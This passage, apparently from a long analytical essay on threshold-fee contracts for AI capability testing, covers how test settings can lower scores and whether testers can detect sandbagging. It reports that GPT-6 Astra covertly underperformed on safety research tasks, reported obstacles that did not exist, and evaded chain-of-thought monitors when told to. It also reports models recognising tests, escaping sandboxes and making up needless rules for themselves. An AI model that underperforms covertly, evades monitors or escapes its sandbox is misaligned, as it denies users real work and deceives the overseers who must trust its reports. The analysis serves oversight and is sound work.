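But Budde also finds that if a court cannot verify every measure in a minimal balanced set, a formal contract can no longer produce ideal effort. A court could check how many tokens the contractor used on the test, but it would struggle to decide whether the engineers had seriously tried. An employer can also appoint a supervisor to do the measuring, as in independent elicitation. Thiele, in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, compares this with investing in extra measures directly and finds that the supervisor is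 better when the measure available for free is distorted enough.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The derivation assumes that the fee changes linearly with the score, but a threshold fee jumps. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, warns that this assumption matters because the best contract for a single task is generally not linear. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend linearity when the agent adjusts effort continuously while watching the results accumulate. Barron and colleagues defend it on the grounds that linear pay gives the agent no reason to gamble. Neither defence fits a single test at the end of a contract.

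The distortion does not depend on the fee being a straight line, though. Under any fee that depends only on the score, the contractor earns as much for lowering the score a point by hiding capability as by removing it. With the costs assumed above, the cheapest way to reach any given score is to do m units of hiding for every unit of removal. Changing the shape of the fee can change the contractor's total effort, but not how it divides that effort between hiding and removal.

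The formula's assumption that hiding and removal cost the same matters more, and it probably makes the fee look better than it is. If hiding costs half as much per unit, the contractor does twice as much of it, and the best fee in the starting case falls from 0.2 to zero. The difference in cost was far greater in the 20-million-dollar example, where restraint lost the contractor 12 million dollars of business and weak testing cost it nothing.

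Schnedler shows that unequal costs also undermine the angle as a way to choose between measures. A congruent measure is sure to beat an equally precise distorted one only if all tasks are equally costly and doing one doesn't change the cost of another. In an example from Budde's 2006 paper, an employer values only one of two tasks, and doing either lowers the cost of the other. If the agent is risk-averse enough, a measure that rewards both tasks equally does better than a perfectly congruent one. These exceptions depend on noise and risk aversion. If the contractor doesn't mind risk, a perfectly congruent measure still gives the best possible result, whatever the costs.

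The same engineers might do both the removal and the hiding, so that time spent on one is unavailable for the other. If only their total hours affect the cost, they will spend all their time on whichever lowers the score faster. The fee works as well as if hiding were impossible when removal is faster, but even a small fee produces only hiding when hiding is faster. This is the most hopeful case for a threshold fee, since the client would only have to make hiding slightly slower than removal. That seems difficult, because an engineer can lower a token cap in a minute.

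Under-eliciting can also save the contractor money on tokens and staff time. If each unit of hiding saves an amount g, the contractor chooses a₂ = bm + g, so it under-elicits even when b is zero. The best fee strength does not change, but the surplus falls by kg − ½g². With g at 0.2, the surplus in the starting case drops from 0.05 to −0.03. The builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof would attend to detail for a fixed price, because some unpaid attention was no burden. An AI contractor on a fixed price would still have a reason to test cheaply, so the client would have to pay for elicitation separately or give the work to somebody else.

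Some contractors might care about the harm that hiding causes. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) finds that a company may do best to appoint a manager who is biased towards whichever of its goals is harder to measure. The company can then offer stronger incentives on the goal it measures well without distorting the manager's choices.

The same idea works in the two-action model. Suppose the contractor cares about the client's loss of 0.5 per unit of hiding as much as the client does, and hiding cannot be negative. The contractor then hides nothing until the fee strength exceeds 0.5, and at 0.5 the surplus is 0.31 instead of 0.05. So a threshold fee is much safer with a laboratory that wants to know how dangerous its model is. Such a laboratory is hard to identify, because every bidder has a reason to claim that it cares.

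### Where threshold pay is the best contract

All-or-nothing pay can be sensible. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) studies an investor who hires a portfolio manager, who decides how hard to work and how much risk to take. Under general conditions, the investor's best contract pays a fixed bonus if the return is above a threshold.

A portfolio manager can gamble to reach the threshold, much as a contractor can choose a noisy test. But the return is the investor's own money, so the investor benefits directly when the manager's work raises it. Performance incentives for missiles and aircraft also reward results the buyer wants.

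Under the threshold fee, careful testing raises the score and loses the contractor money. Palomino and Prat's result would therefore support a bonus for a tester who got a model to complete a dangerous task, but not paying the model's developer for a low score. With the bonus, the tester would work towards a high score, which is also what the client would want.

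## How much the choice of test conditions can lower a score

In the worked example, weak testing lowered the model's score by an assumed 12 points. The contractor could lower a score by changing the computing budget, the number of attempts, the tools and scaffold, the prompts, any further training, the version of the model, or whether its safeguards are on. On some tests, changing just one of these settings shifts the score by about 12 points, while on others the same change has almost no effect. The contractor could give a respectable reason for choosing a weak option for each setting.

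### Computing budget

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of the budget on seven benchmarks, including the two cyber tests described earlier. On the other five, they tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold, which alternates between reasoning and action.

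Each model ran every task ten times. In five runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any answer was correct. A run ended early if the model kept giving the same answer.

TerminalBench tests models on command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro on software engineering, FrontierMath on advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam on expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench on clinical reasoning. For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the budget that published evaluations typically allow and then raised it. The table lists the average gain across the six models. Where published budgets span a range, the table lists the top of the range and the gain from that point.

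| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Points gained from larger budget | Points gained from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
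| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, because a model that resubmits also uses more tokens, so one cannot add them together.

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a contractor that kept to the typical budget would have lowered the average score by almost exactly the 12 points in the example. However, the gains from a larger budget varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points also comes from only 12 tasks, so it amounts to fewer than two tasks. The Humanity's Last Exam result is firmer because it comes from 100 questions.

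The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro came from comparing budgets of 16 million and 30 million tokens, both of which are large, so it doesn't show how much a small budget would lower the score. Published evaluations of that benchmark have allowed as few as 473,000 tokens, and a contractor could cite them as precedent for a much tighter cap. HealthBench is a better example of a test on which the budget hardly matters, since a budget more than 600 times the typical one added only 0.3 points.

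The cyber results came from earlier testing, in which the models always learned whether they had succeeded. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, attempted the 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving when they reached the cap. Five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

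McFadyen and colleagues count a model as "still improving" if it gained more than about 0.3 points from the last doubling of its budget. Each model made 355 runs at the capture-the-flag tasks, so two extra successes would be enough. The finding therefore does not show that a budget above 50 million tokens would add many points. However, McFadyen and colleagues name these tasks as one of the two clearest cases in which even the enlarged budget was too small to show a model's limit.

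Newer models also gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A budget cap that was reasonable when the client signed the contract could therefore understate the finished model's capabilities by more than either side expected, even if nobody changed the cap.

Testers may set a low cap innocently, to save money. At 50 million tokens per run, the 355 runs could use nearly 18 billion tokens for a single model. With a cap of 1 million, they could use at most 355 million.

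### Number of attempts

Letting a model resubmit answers raised its score on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 if it did not.

A contractor could defend allowing only one submission by arguing that a user who cannot check the answers gains little from a list of ten with only one correct. This is a fair argument about medical advice, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider feedback most realistic where the answer can be checked outside the model, for example by running code. The contractor might reply that failed attacks alert the target, which is sometimes true.

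Giving a model more attempts can lower its score if each attempt is shorter. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse. With a smaller total budget, splitting it lowered the average score on FrontierMath and both software benchmarks, because no single run was long enough. A contractor could truthfully report that it gave its model ten attempts at every task when one attempt ten times as long would have scored higher.

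### Tools, scaffold and prompts

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The simplest had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another had it write a complete plan before it started. The third gave it three roles: planner, actor and reviewer. Starace tested all three scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5.

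The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs with a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the others, which may explain part of the gap. The contractor chooses both the scaffold and the tools, though a client might still want to know which was responsible.

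Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this. No single scaffold suited every model, either. On the harder questions, the three-role version beat the simplest one for the Anthropic models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. So if a contractor used one standard scaffold for fairness, the client would have to try others to find out whether it suited the model.

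METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in 2024 that elicitation made more difference than the model version on certain tasks, according to *Frontier Lag*. Starace cites a 2026 comparison of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga, in which changing the scaffold left the ranking of models stable but made their absolute scores harder to predict. A buyer who only wants the best model can rely on the ranking, but a threshold fee depends on the absolute score.

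A contractor may use a basic scaffold simply to save staff time, with no intent to lower the score. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting scaffolds to two models and gave the other models in the study less attention.

A contractor could cite safety as a reason to withhold tools, especially an internet connection. Testers usually confine a model to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems, and models sometimes escape. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. A laboratory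 with a model like Mythos 5 would have good reason to keep it off the internet, although a real attacker would not impose that limit.

Testers can also turn off a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. Starace planned to leave reasoning on but turned it off for every model because costs rose unpredictably in trial runs. Starace disclosed the change and had no fee to gain, but a contractor could make the same choice and give the same reason.

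Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that, in pre-release tests on chemical weapons tasks, Mythos 5 gave more help to experts who had more scientific expertise or put more work into elicitation. It struggled to produce ideas beyond the published literature unless the tester used specialised prompts. A contractor could therefore lower a model's score by using one plain prompt throughout, and could defend the choice by saying that it wanted to treat all models alike or that ordinary users do not write elaborate prompts.

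### Further training and the version tested

Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests. If testers use the ordinary version, a refusal can count as a failure even though the model could have answered correctly. For much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with these safeguards removed. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

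Testers can also train the model on tasks similar to those in the test, which can improve its performance and may recover ability that a sandbagging model withholds. The contractor has plausible reasons to avoid this: training costs money, it produces a more dangerous model that somebody has to guard, and it may teach the model a skill it did not have. The last reason is the most serious, but it is weaker if the attacker the client worries about could do the same training.

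The contractor also chooses which version to test. Laboratories save many snapshots of a model during training. Thorough testing takes weeks, so testers often have to start before the final version is ready. Anthropic's helpful-only version came from an earlier snapshot than the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

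An early version of a model can be stronger than a later one. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that was better at AI research than the released one. A contractor could therefore submit the weakest of its snapshots for testing. It would then have to deliver that snapshot, or argue that the difference from the delivered model was too small to matter.

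Researchers with no fee at stake often test outdated or weaker models too. *Frontier Lag* examined thousands of academic papers and compared the models they tested with the best one available at the time. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that stated when they did their testing, the median gap was 3.52 points. The study did not establish why researchers chose these models, but publication delays and lack of access are possible explanations.

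### Safeguards and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Developers often add safeguards outside the model, such as programs called classifiers that screen requests for dangerous topics. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that passed cyber and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as writing code to exploit a software flaw. If Anthropic had been the contractor in the example, it could have obtained either score by choosing which version to test.

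Outside testers generally had access only to Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they handled blocked questions. Artificial Analysis, which publishes an index of model performance, counted the older model's answers toward Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the older model's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures.

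That difference of almost 38 points comes from a decision about how to score refusals. A drop that large would very probably earn the fee even for a model that averages 80, without the password-locking that seemed necessary for such a model. A broad average would not reveal the problem. The same scoring change lowered Fable's result on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Testers could detect these blocks, because a refused request came back with a reason and Anthropic's coding program recorded any switch to the older model in a separate log. Another safeguard was designed to work without the user knowing. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which said Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with developing frontier language models, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by changing the prompt, adjusting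 the model's internal calculations, or adding a small set of specially trained weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", and that Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it appalling that Anthropic had restricted his access in this way. The company had disclosed the policy in a 319-page system card, but users could not tell when it applied. Anyone testing Fable 5's ability to do AI research therefore could not have known whether a poor answer was due to the model's limits or the safeguard.

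Anthropic argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguard avoided helping the people most willing to break those terms. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But it soon backed down, telling Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The revised system card, dated two days after the launch, describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

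The hidden safeguard lasted only about two days, and none of the critics Goldman quotes points to a test result that it lowered. The episode shows that a developer can weaken a model's answers without telling users, but not how much this would lower a score.

Complaints continued after the change. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic executive, Edwin Arbus, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage users' work. He again called the secrecy a mistake and attributed some of the newer complaints to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. A tester who sees a weak result would therefore have to consider self-imposed rules as a possible cause, along with inability and blocking.

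Companies also adjust safeguards after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many harmless requests had triggered them. Even a contractor acting in good faith could test its model behind strict classifiers, collect the fee, and relax the classifiers a few weeks later when customers complained.

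The innocent reason to leave safeguards on during testing is that users will only ever use the model with them. This is a good reason if the client wants to know how risky a public release would be, but not if the client will receive the weights, since anyone who has them, including a thief, can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

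### What full elicitation could mean

A client cannot reliably prevent all this by requiring "full" elicitation, because testers cannot know when they have reached it. McFadyen and colleagues used budgets of up to 100 million tokens and still describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

A more useful standard is based on a bounding user, the strongest user the client needs to worry about. Elicitation is adequate if the testers had at least as much skill, time, computing power and access to the model as that user. The client can then treat the score as a rough upper limit on what any weaker user could achieve. The testers do not have to imitate the bounding user exactly, because a few experts with a large budget might do as well in a week as a less skilled group could in several months, but somebody has to judge whether the two efforts are comparable.

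The choice of bounding user can decide whether the client owes the fee. Suppose a lone criminal with ordinary public access could get a score of 45 from the model in the example, while a state that had stolen the weights could train it further and get 70. The contractor earns 20 million dollars if the contract names the criminal as the bounding user and nothing if it names the state. Testing with safeguards on and without further training could be adequate for the criminal but not for the state.

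The standard also changes over time. If somebody publishes a better scaffold next year, the same criminal could get more out of the same model, so a test that was adequate at delivery may become inadequate. The client would have to repeat it periodically. If anyone can download the weights, the testers would have to match what the entire research community could get out of the model, which no team can do.

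### Why under-elicitation is hard to prove

Suppose the contractor caps its test at 1 million tokens, reports a score of 44 and collects the fee. A year later, the client tests the model with 10 million tokens and gets 56. The client now knows the first test was weaker, but it still has to show that the contractor should have run a stronger one.

The contractor has several possible answers, all of which could be true. It could say that 1 million tokens was a typical published budget for a demanding benchmark, as it was for FrontierMath, that the attacker named in the contract would not have spent more, or that the client used a scaffold that did not exist at the time of the first test.

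Weak testing is not good evidence of bad intentions, because honest researchers often do it. Neither the academics in *Frontier Lag* nor Starace had a threshold fee to earn.

Small reductions also add up. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance but together preserve only 63%. In the running example, five such settings would lower the average from 56 to about 43, low enough to make the fee very likely. A reviewer who examined the settings one at a time would find nothing to object to. The multiplication is only a rough guide, since settings interact and a larger budget can sometimes make up for a poor scaffold.

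The client might learn more by comparing the test conditions with those the contractor used in its other work. A laboratory that advertises its model's programming skill has a strong incentive to use a large budget and a carefully adapted scaffold for those results. If the same laboratory allowed only one short attempt on the cyberattack test, cost would be a less convincing excuse. This would not prove that the laboratory meant to lower the score, because it might care more about the results its customers read.

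### What a report on the test has to disclose

A client can judge whether elicitation was adequate only if it knows the test conditions. The table lists what the contractor would have to report about each condition.

| Test condition | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Computing budget | Scores at several token caps, and how many failed runs ended because the tokens ran out |
| Attempts | Runs per task, submissions allowed in each, any feedback, and which answers counted |
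| Tools and scaffold | The tools, the scaffold's code, the reasoning setting, and the results of every scaffold tried |
| Prompts | The full text, and how much staff time went into improving it |
| Further training | The method and data, or the reason for doing none |
| Version | The exact snapshot, the date of the test, and any differences from the delivered model |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, how many tasks they blocked or passed to another model, and how those tasks counted |

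The contractor should also name the bounding user it assumed, because whether the settings are adequate can depend on the user.

Scores at several token caps are especially useful, because the client can look up the result for whatever budget it thinks an attacker would have. It also helps to know how runs ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' condition without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used up all their tokens, compared with 5.8% of FrontierMath runs. A high percentage suggests that the cap lowered the score, but a low one is less informative, because a run can also end early if a poor scaffold leaves the model stuck on one answer.

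Few published studies report nearly this much detail. *Frontier Lag* found that only 18.4% of the papers it examined in full gave the evaluation date, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. It proposes a 13-item checklist for academic papers. A government client could ask for more than a journal does, since it is paying for the work and can keep prompts about weapons confidential.

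The client would still depend on the contractor to fill in the report truthfully. It could check some entries, such as the number of tokens, against the logs, but it would find it harder to check whether the contractor had tried a better scaffold and left out the result. Even a complete and truthful report describes only the test conditions, so a client that relies on it has to assume that the model performed as well as it could under them.

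## Models that hold back on tests, and whether testers can tell

A model that sandbags could average 44 when it can reach 56, even if the contractor gives it a large budget, a good scaffold and many attempts. Even a complete and truthful report on the test conditions would not reveal the sandbagging.

The contractor may not have intended the model to underperform. Besides the failed unlearning described earlier, Taylor and colleagues mention training meant to stop a model from refusing requests as a possible cause. Testers want a model that cooperates fully, but if the training discourages only open refusals, the model may keep underperforming without openly refusing. A model might also hold back for reasons its developer never discovers.

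### Why the fee discourages looking

Suppose the model in the example holds back 12 points without anyone arranging it. It averages 44 on the test, and the contractor's expected fee is $18.7 million. If the contractor finds and fixes the problem, the average rises to 56 and the expected fee falls to $1.3 million. A contractor that sees a one-in-ten chance of this problem would lose about $1.7 million on average by running a check that was certain to find it, plus the cost of the check. If the check finds nothing, the fee stays the same.

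A contractor can take advantage of a model's sandbagging just by leaving a low score unexplained. Nobody has to give an order, as they would even to lower a token cap.

Laboratories usually have a commercial reason to look for underperformance, because customers complain when a model does poor work. Hardly any customer would complain that a model was bad at planning a chemical attack, so laboratories have little commercial reason to look for underperformance in the most dangerous abilities, and the threshold fee further discourages them from looking.

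### What models do when researchers set it up

Much of the early evidence comes from artificial situations. Taylor and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which models schemed in scenarios researchers had written for the purpose. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes similar work from 2025 with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The two companies looked for covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, and found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the experiments did not measure how often a model holds back in ordinary work.

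Artificial tests are still useful for finding out whether anyone would notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company instructed its flagship model Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Each model answered every question three times. The instruction lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop of almost 16 points, which would be more than enough to earn the fee in the running example.

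A second AI system then read each model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, and looked for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI had also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of 50 software tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which had access to the full record of each attempt, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

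Astra did all this on instruction, so the result shows its ability, not its inclinations. In the same tests, Astra could not conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text, so it would probably leave traces if a deception required much planning, though deliberately getting a multiple-choice question wrong requires little.

Astra also needs to write down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. The AI Security Institute estimated how long competition mathematics problems could get, in working time, before a model that wrote out no steps solved only half of them. Its estimates were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

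### Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in the dangerous-capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in early 2026. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from four versions of the model: two from partway through training, the final one, and one without the usual safeguards. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes, low helpfulness, and any sign that Opus had considered these. A researcher reviewed the grader's findings on every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging, or at least 3 out of 10 for anything else unusual or concerning. The review found no explicit sandbagging.

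Finding no cases in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, if the grader misses nothing. But nobody checked the transcripts the grader cleared. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 scored transcripts more leniently when it believed a Claude model had written them. That experiment concerned safe behaviour in general, so it does not show that the grader overlooked sandbagging. Still, using a grader from another company would have avoided this doubt.

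Anthropic's other check did not depend on what the model wrote. If a model learned to sandbag partway through training, its scores on some tasks should fall as training went on. Among about 200 tasks, Anthropic looked for those on which a fairly poor result from an earlier version still beat a fairly good result from a later one. It found eight:

| Tasks with falling scores | Anthropic's explanation |
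|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Scores were already near the maximum, and models could exploit flaws in the tasks |
| Three on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Later versions refused, but the version without safeguards did well |
| One on cyberattacks | A quirk that appeared only when the model had less room for text |
| Two more on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No clear explanation, though a brief investigation suggested a harmless cause |

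This method is reasonable, and a client could ask for the same comparison. It would miss a tendency already present in the first version tested. It also produces unresolved results, such as those on the last two tasks, which somebody has to follow up. Anthropic, which had no threshold fee at stake, published those results.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's caution that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected" by such an assessment. Mowshowitz thinks comparing related abilities is a better defence. If a model is strong at ordinary chemistry but oddly weak at the parts that matter for weapons, the testers should ask why.

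Such comparisons can be hard to interpret, as a disagreement over another test shows. Anthropic gave models a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. With extended reasoning turned off, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16% of attempts, compared with 26% for the older Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz found the decline suspicious. Anthropic thought it was almost certainly not sandbagging, because Opus 4.6 had scored well under other conditions, including 46% when it could plan in private. Anthropic's reading seems more likely, since a model hiding this ability would probably have scored low in the private condition too, but a client that had received only the 16% result could not have made that argument.

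### Whether models recognise a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test.

Anthropic also monitored internal activity in Opus 4.6 that corresponds to suspicion of being tested. It found genuine cases in about one in every 1,000 transcripts from one stage of training. In one, the model had to use a database that nobody had set up, and in another it had to prove a false theorem. Both times it considered whether the broken task was a test.

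Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did. But Mowshowitz quotes further analysis suggesting that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while most other behaviour changed little. Awareness of a test therefore seems to have improved its conduct somewhat. The experiment did not measure performance on capability tests.

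The rates for Astra are higher. To simulate ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. In scenarios built to test for deception and sabotage, Apollo Research found rates of 41.1% for Astra at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

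The trend has continued. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily hold back on it; many people try harder when they know they are being examined. But given these figures, a client cannot assume that a model lacks the information it would need to sandbag, especially on a capture-the-flag task, which hardly resembles anything an ordinary user would ask for.

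### GPT-6 Astra's underperformance in ordinary work

The clearest evidence of a model underperforming without being told to comes from OpenAI's use of Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI published in November. The company's researchers had noticed that on safety and alignment tasks, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself.

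The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* dates the discovery to August 20, about two weeks before Astra's release. A researcher had been using Astra on a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models. The project made no progress for several days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to a different model.

Tests designed to catch this kind of behaviour had missed it. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute placed Astra in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. In a simulated research project run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Sol looked much worse in that simulation, but OpenAI later found that only Astra did noticeably less work on safety research.

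OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks to check the researchers' complaints. According to IT之家, the two versions of each task used technically identical code, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. How much of the work the model had done was measured against a hidden list of criteria. Astra met about 10% of the criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

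This design solves a problem that affects most evidence of sandbagging. A low score might just mean that the model cannot do the task, but Astra did better on the same code with different labels. OpenAI also recalculated the gap after leaving out certain runs:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those in which the reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
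| Also those in which the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Almost four fifths of the gap remained after OpenAI removed every refusal and every stated decision to hold back, so a monitor that flagged only admissions would have missed most of the effect. The last row suggests that ethical doubt contributed to the gap. This evidence is weaker than that from the matched tasks, because removing the runs with doubts may also have removed the tasks that were hardest or looked most suspicious.

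The problem also appeared when OpenAI's staff used Astra in their daily work. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capability requests. Ethical doubt appeared in 7.9% of safety and alignment requests and 2.9% of capability requests. The two groups were not matched, so they may have differed in other ways. OpenAI regards the 0.25% as a possible lower bound because the experiment had shown that underperformance often occurs without a stated decision.

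OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence whether the company would deploy it, or that it was strategically obstructing safety research. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution, and the gap grew by half when the instructions told Astra to be careful. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said around the September launch that he was "very worried" about sandbagging on safety tasks. In November he suggested that the model considered such tasks "sketchy" but did not want to refuse openly. OpenAI could not rule out motives that never appeared in the chain of thought. Mowshowitz is much more alarmed, and calls silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do.

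The motive matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust Astra with safety research, but less for a threshold fee, because an overcautious model and a scheming one can produce the same low score. Overcaution might even be the more likely cause of a misleadingly low score, since a request to break into a network looks more suspicious than most safety research. In one case IT之家 describes, Astra narrowed its analysis of how to exploit software flaws without clearly explaining why.

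Nobody has shown that Astra held back in this way on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Its cyber results were strong enough for OpenAI to place it in the highest risk category, so any underperformance on those tests did not hide the danger.

Open refusals cause less trouble because testers can count them. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, below the company's indicative threshold of 80%. The score was 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct. That correction gives a cautious upper estimate for a model that refuses openly, but testers cannot apply it to poor answers that look like honest attempts.

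OpenAI has not found the cause of Astra's behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for highly graded answers. In certain tests, one automated grader had given higher grades to quiet underperformance than to either refusal or full completion, but OpenAI could not establish that it was responsible. The researchers also suspected a particular set of training examples. The gap disappeared when they reversed the changes those examples had made to the model's weights, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone explained the behaviour.

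### A blind test of the testers

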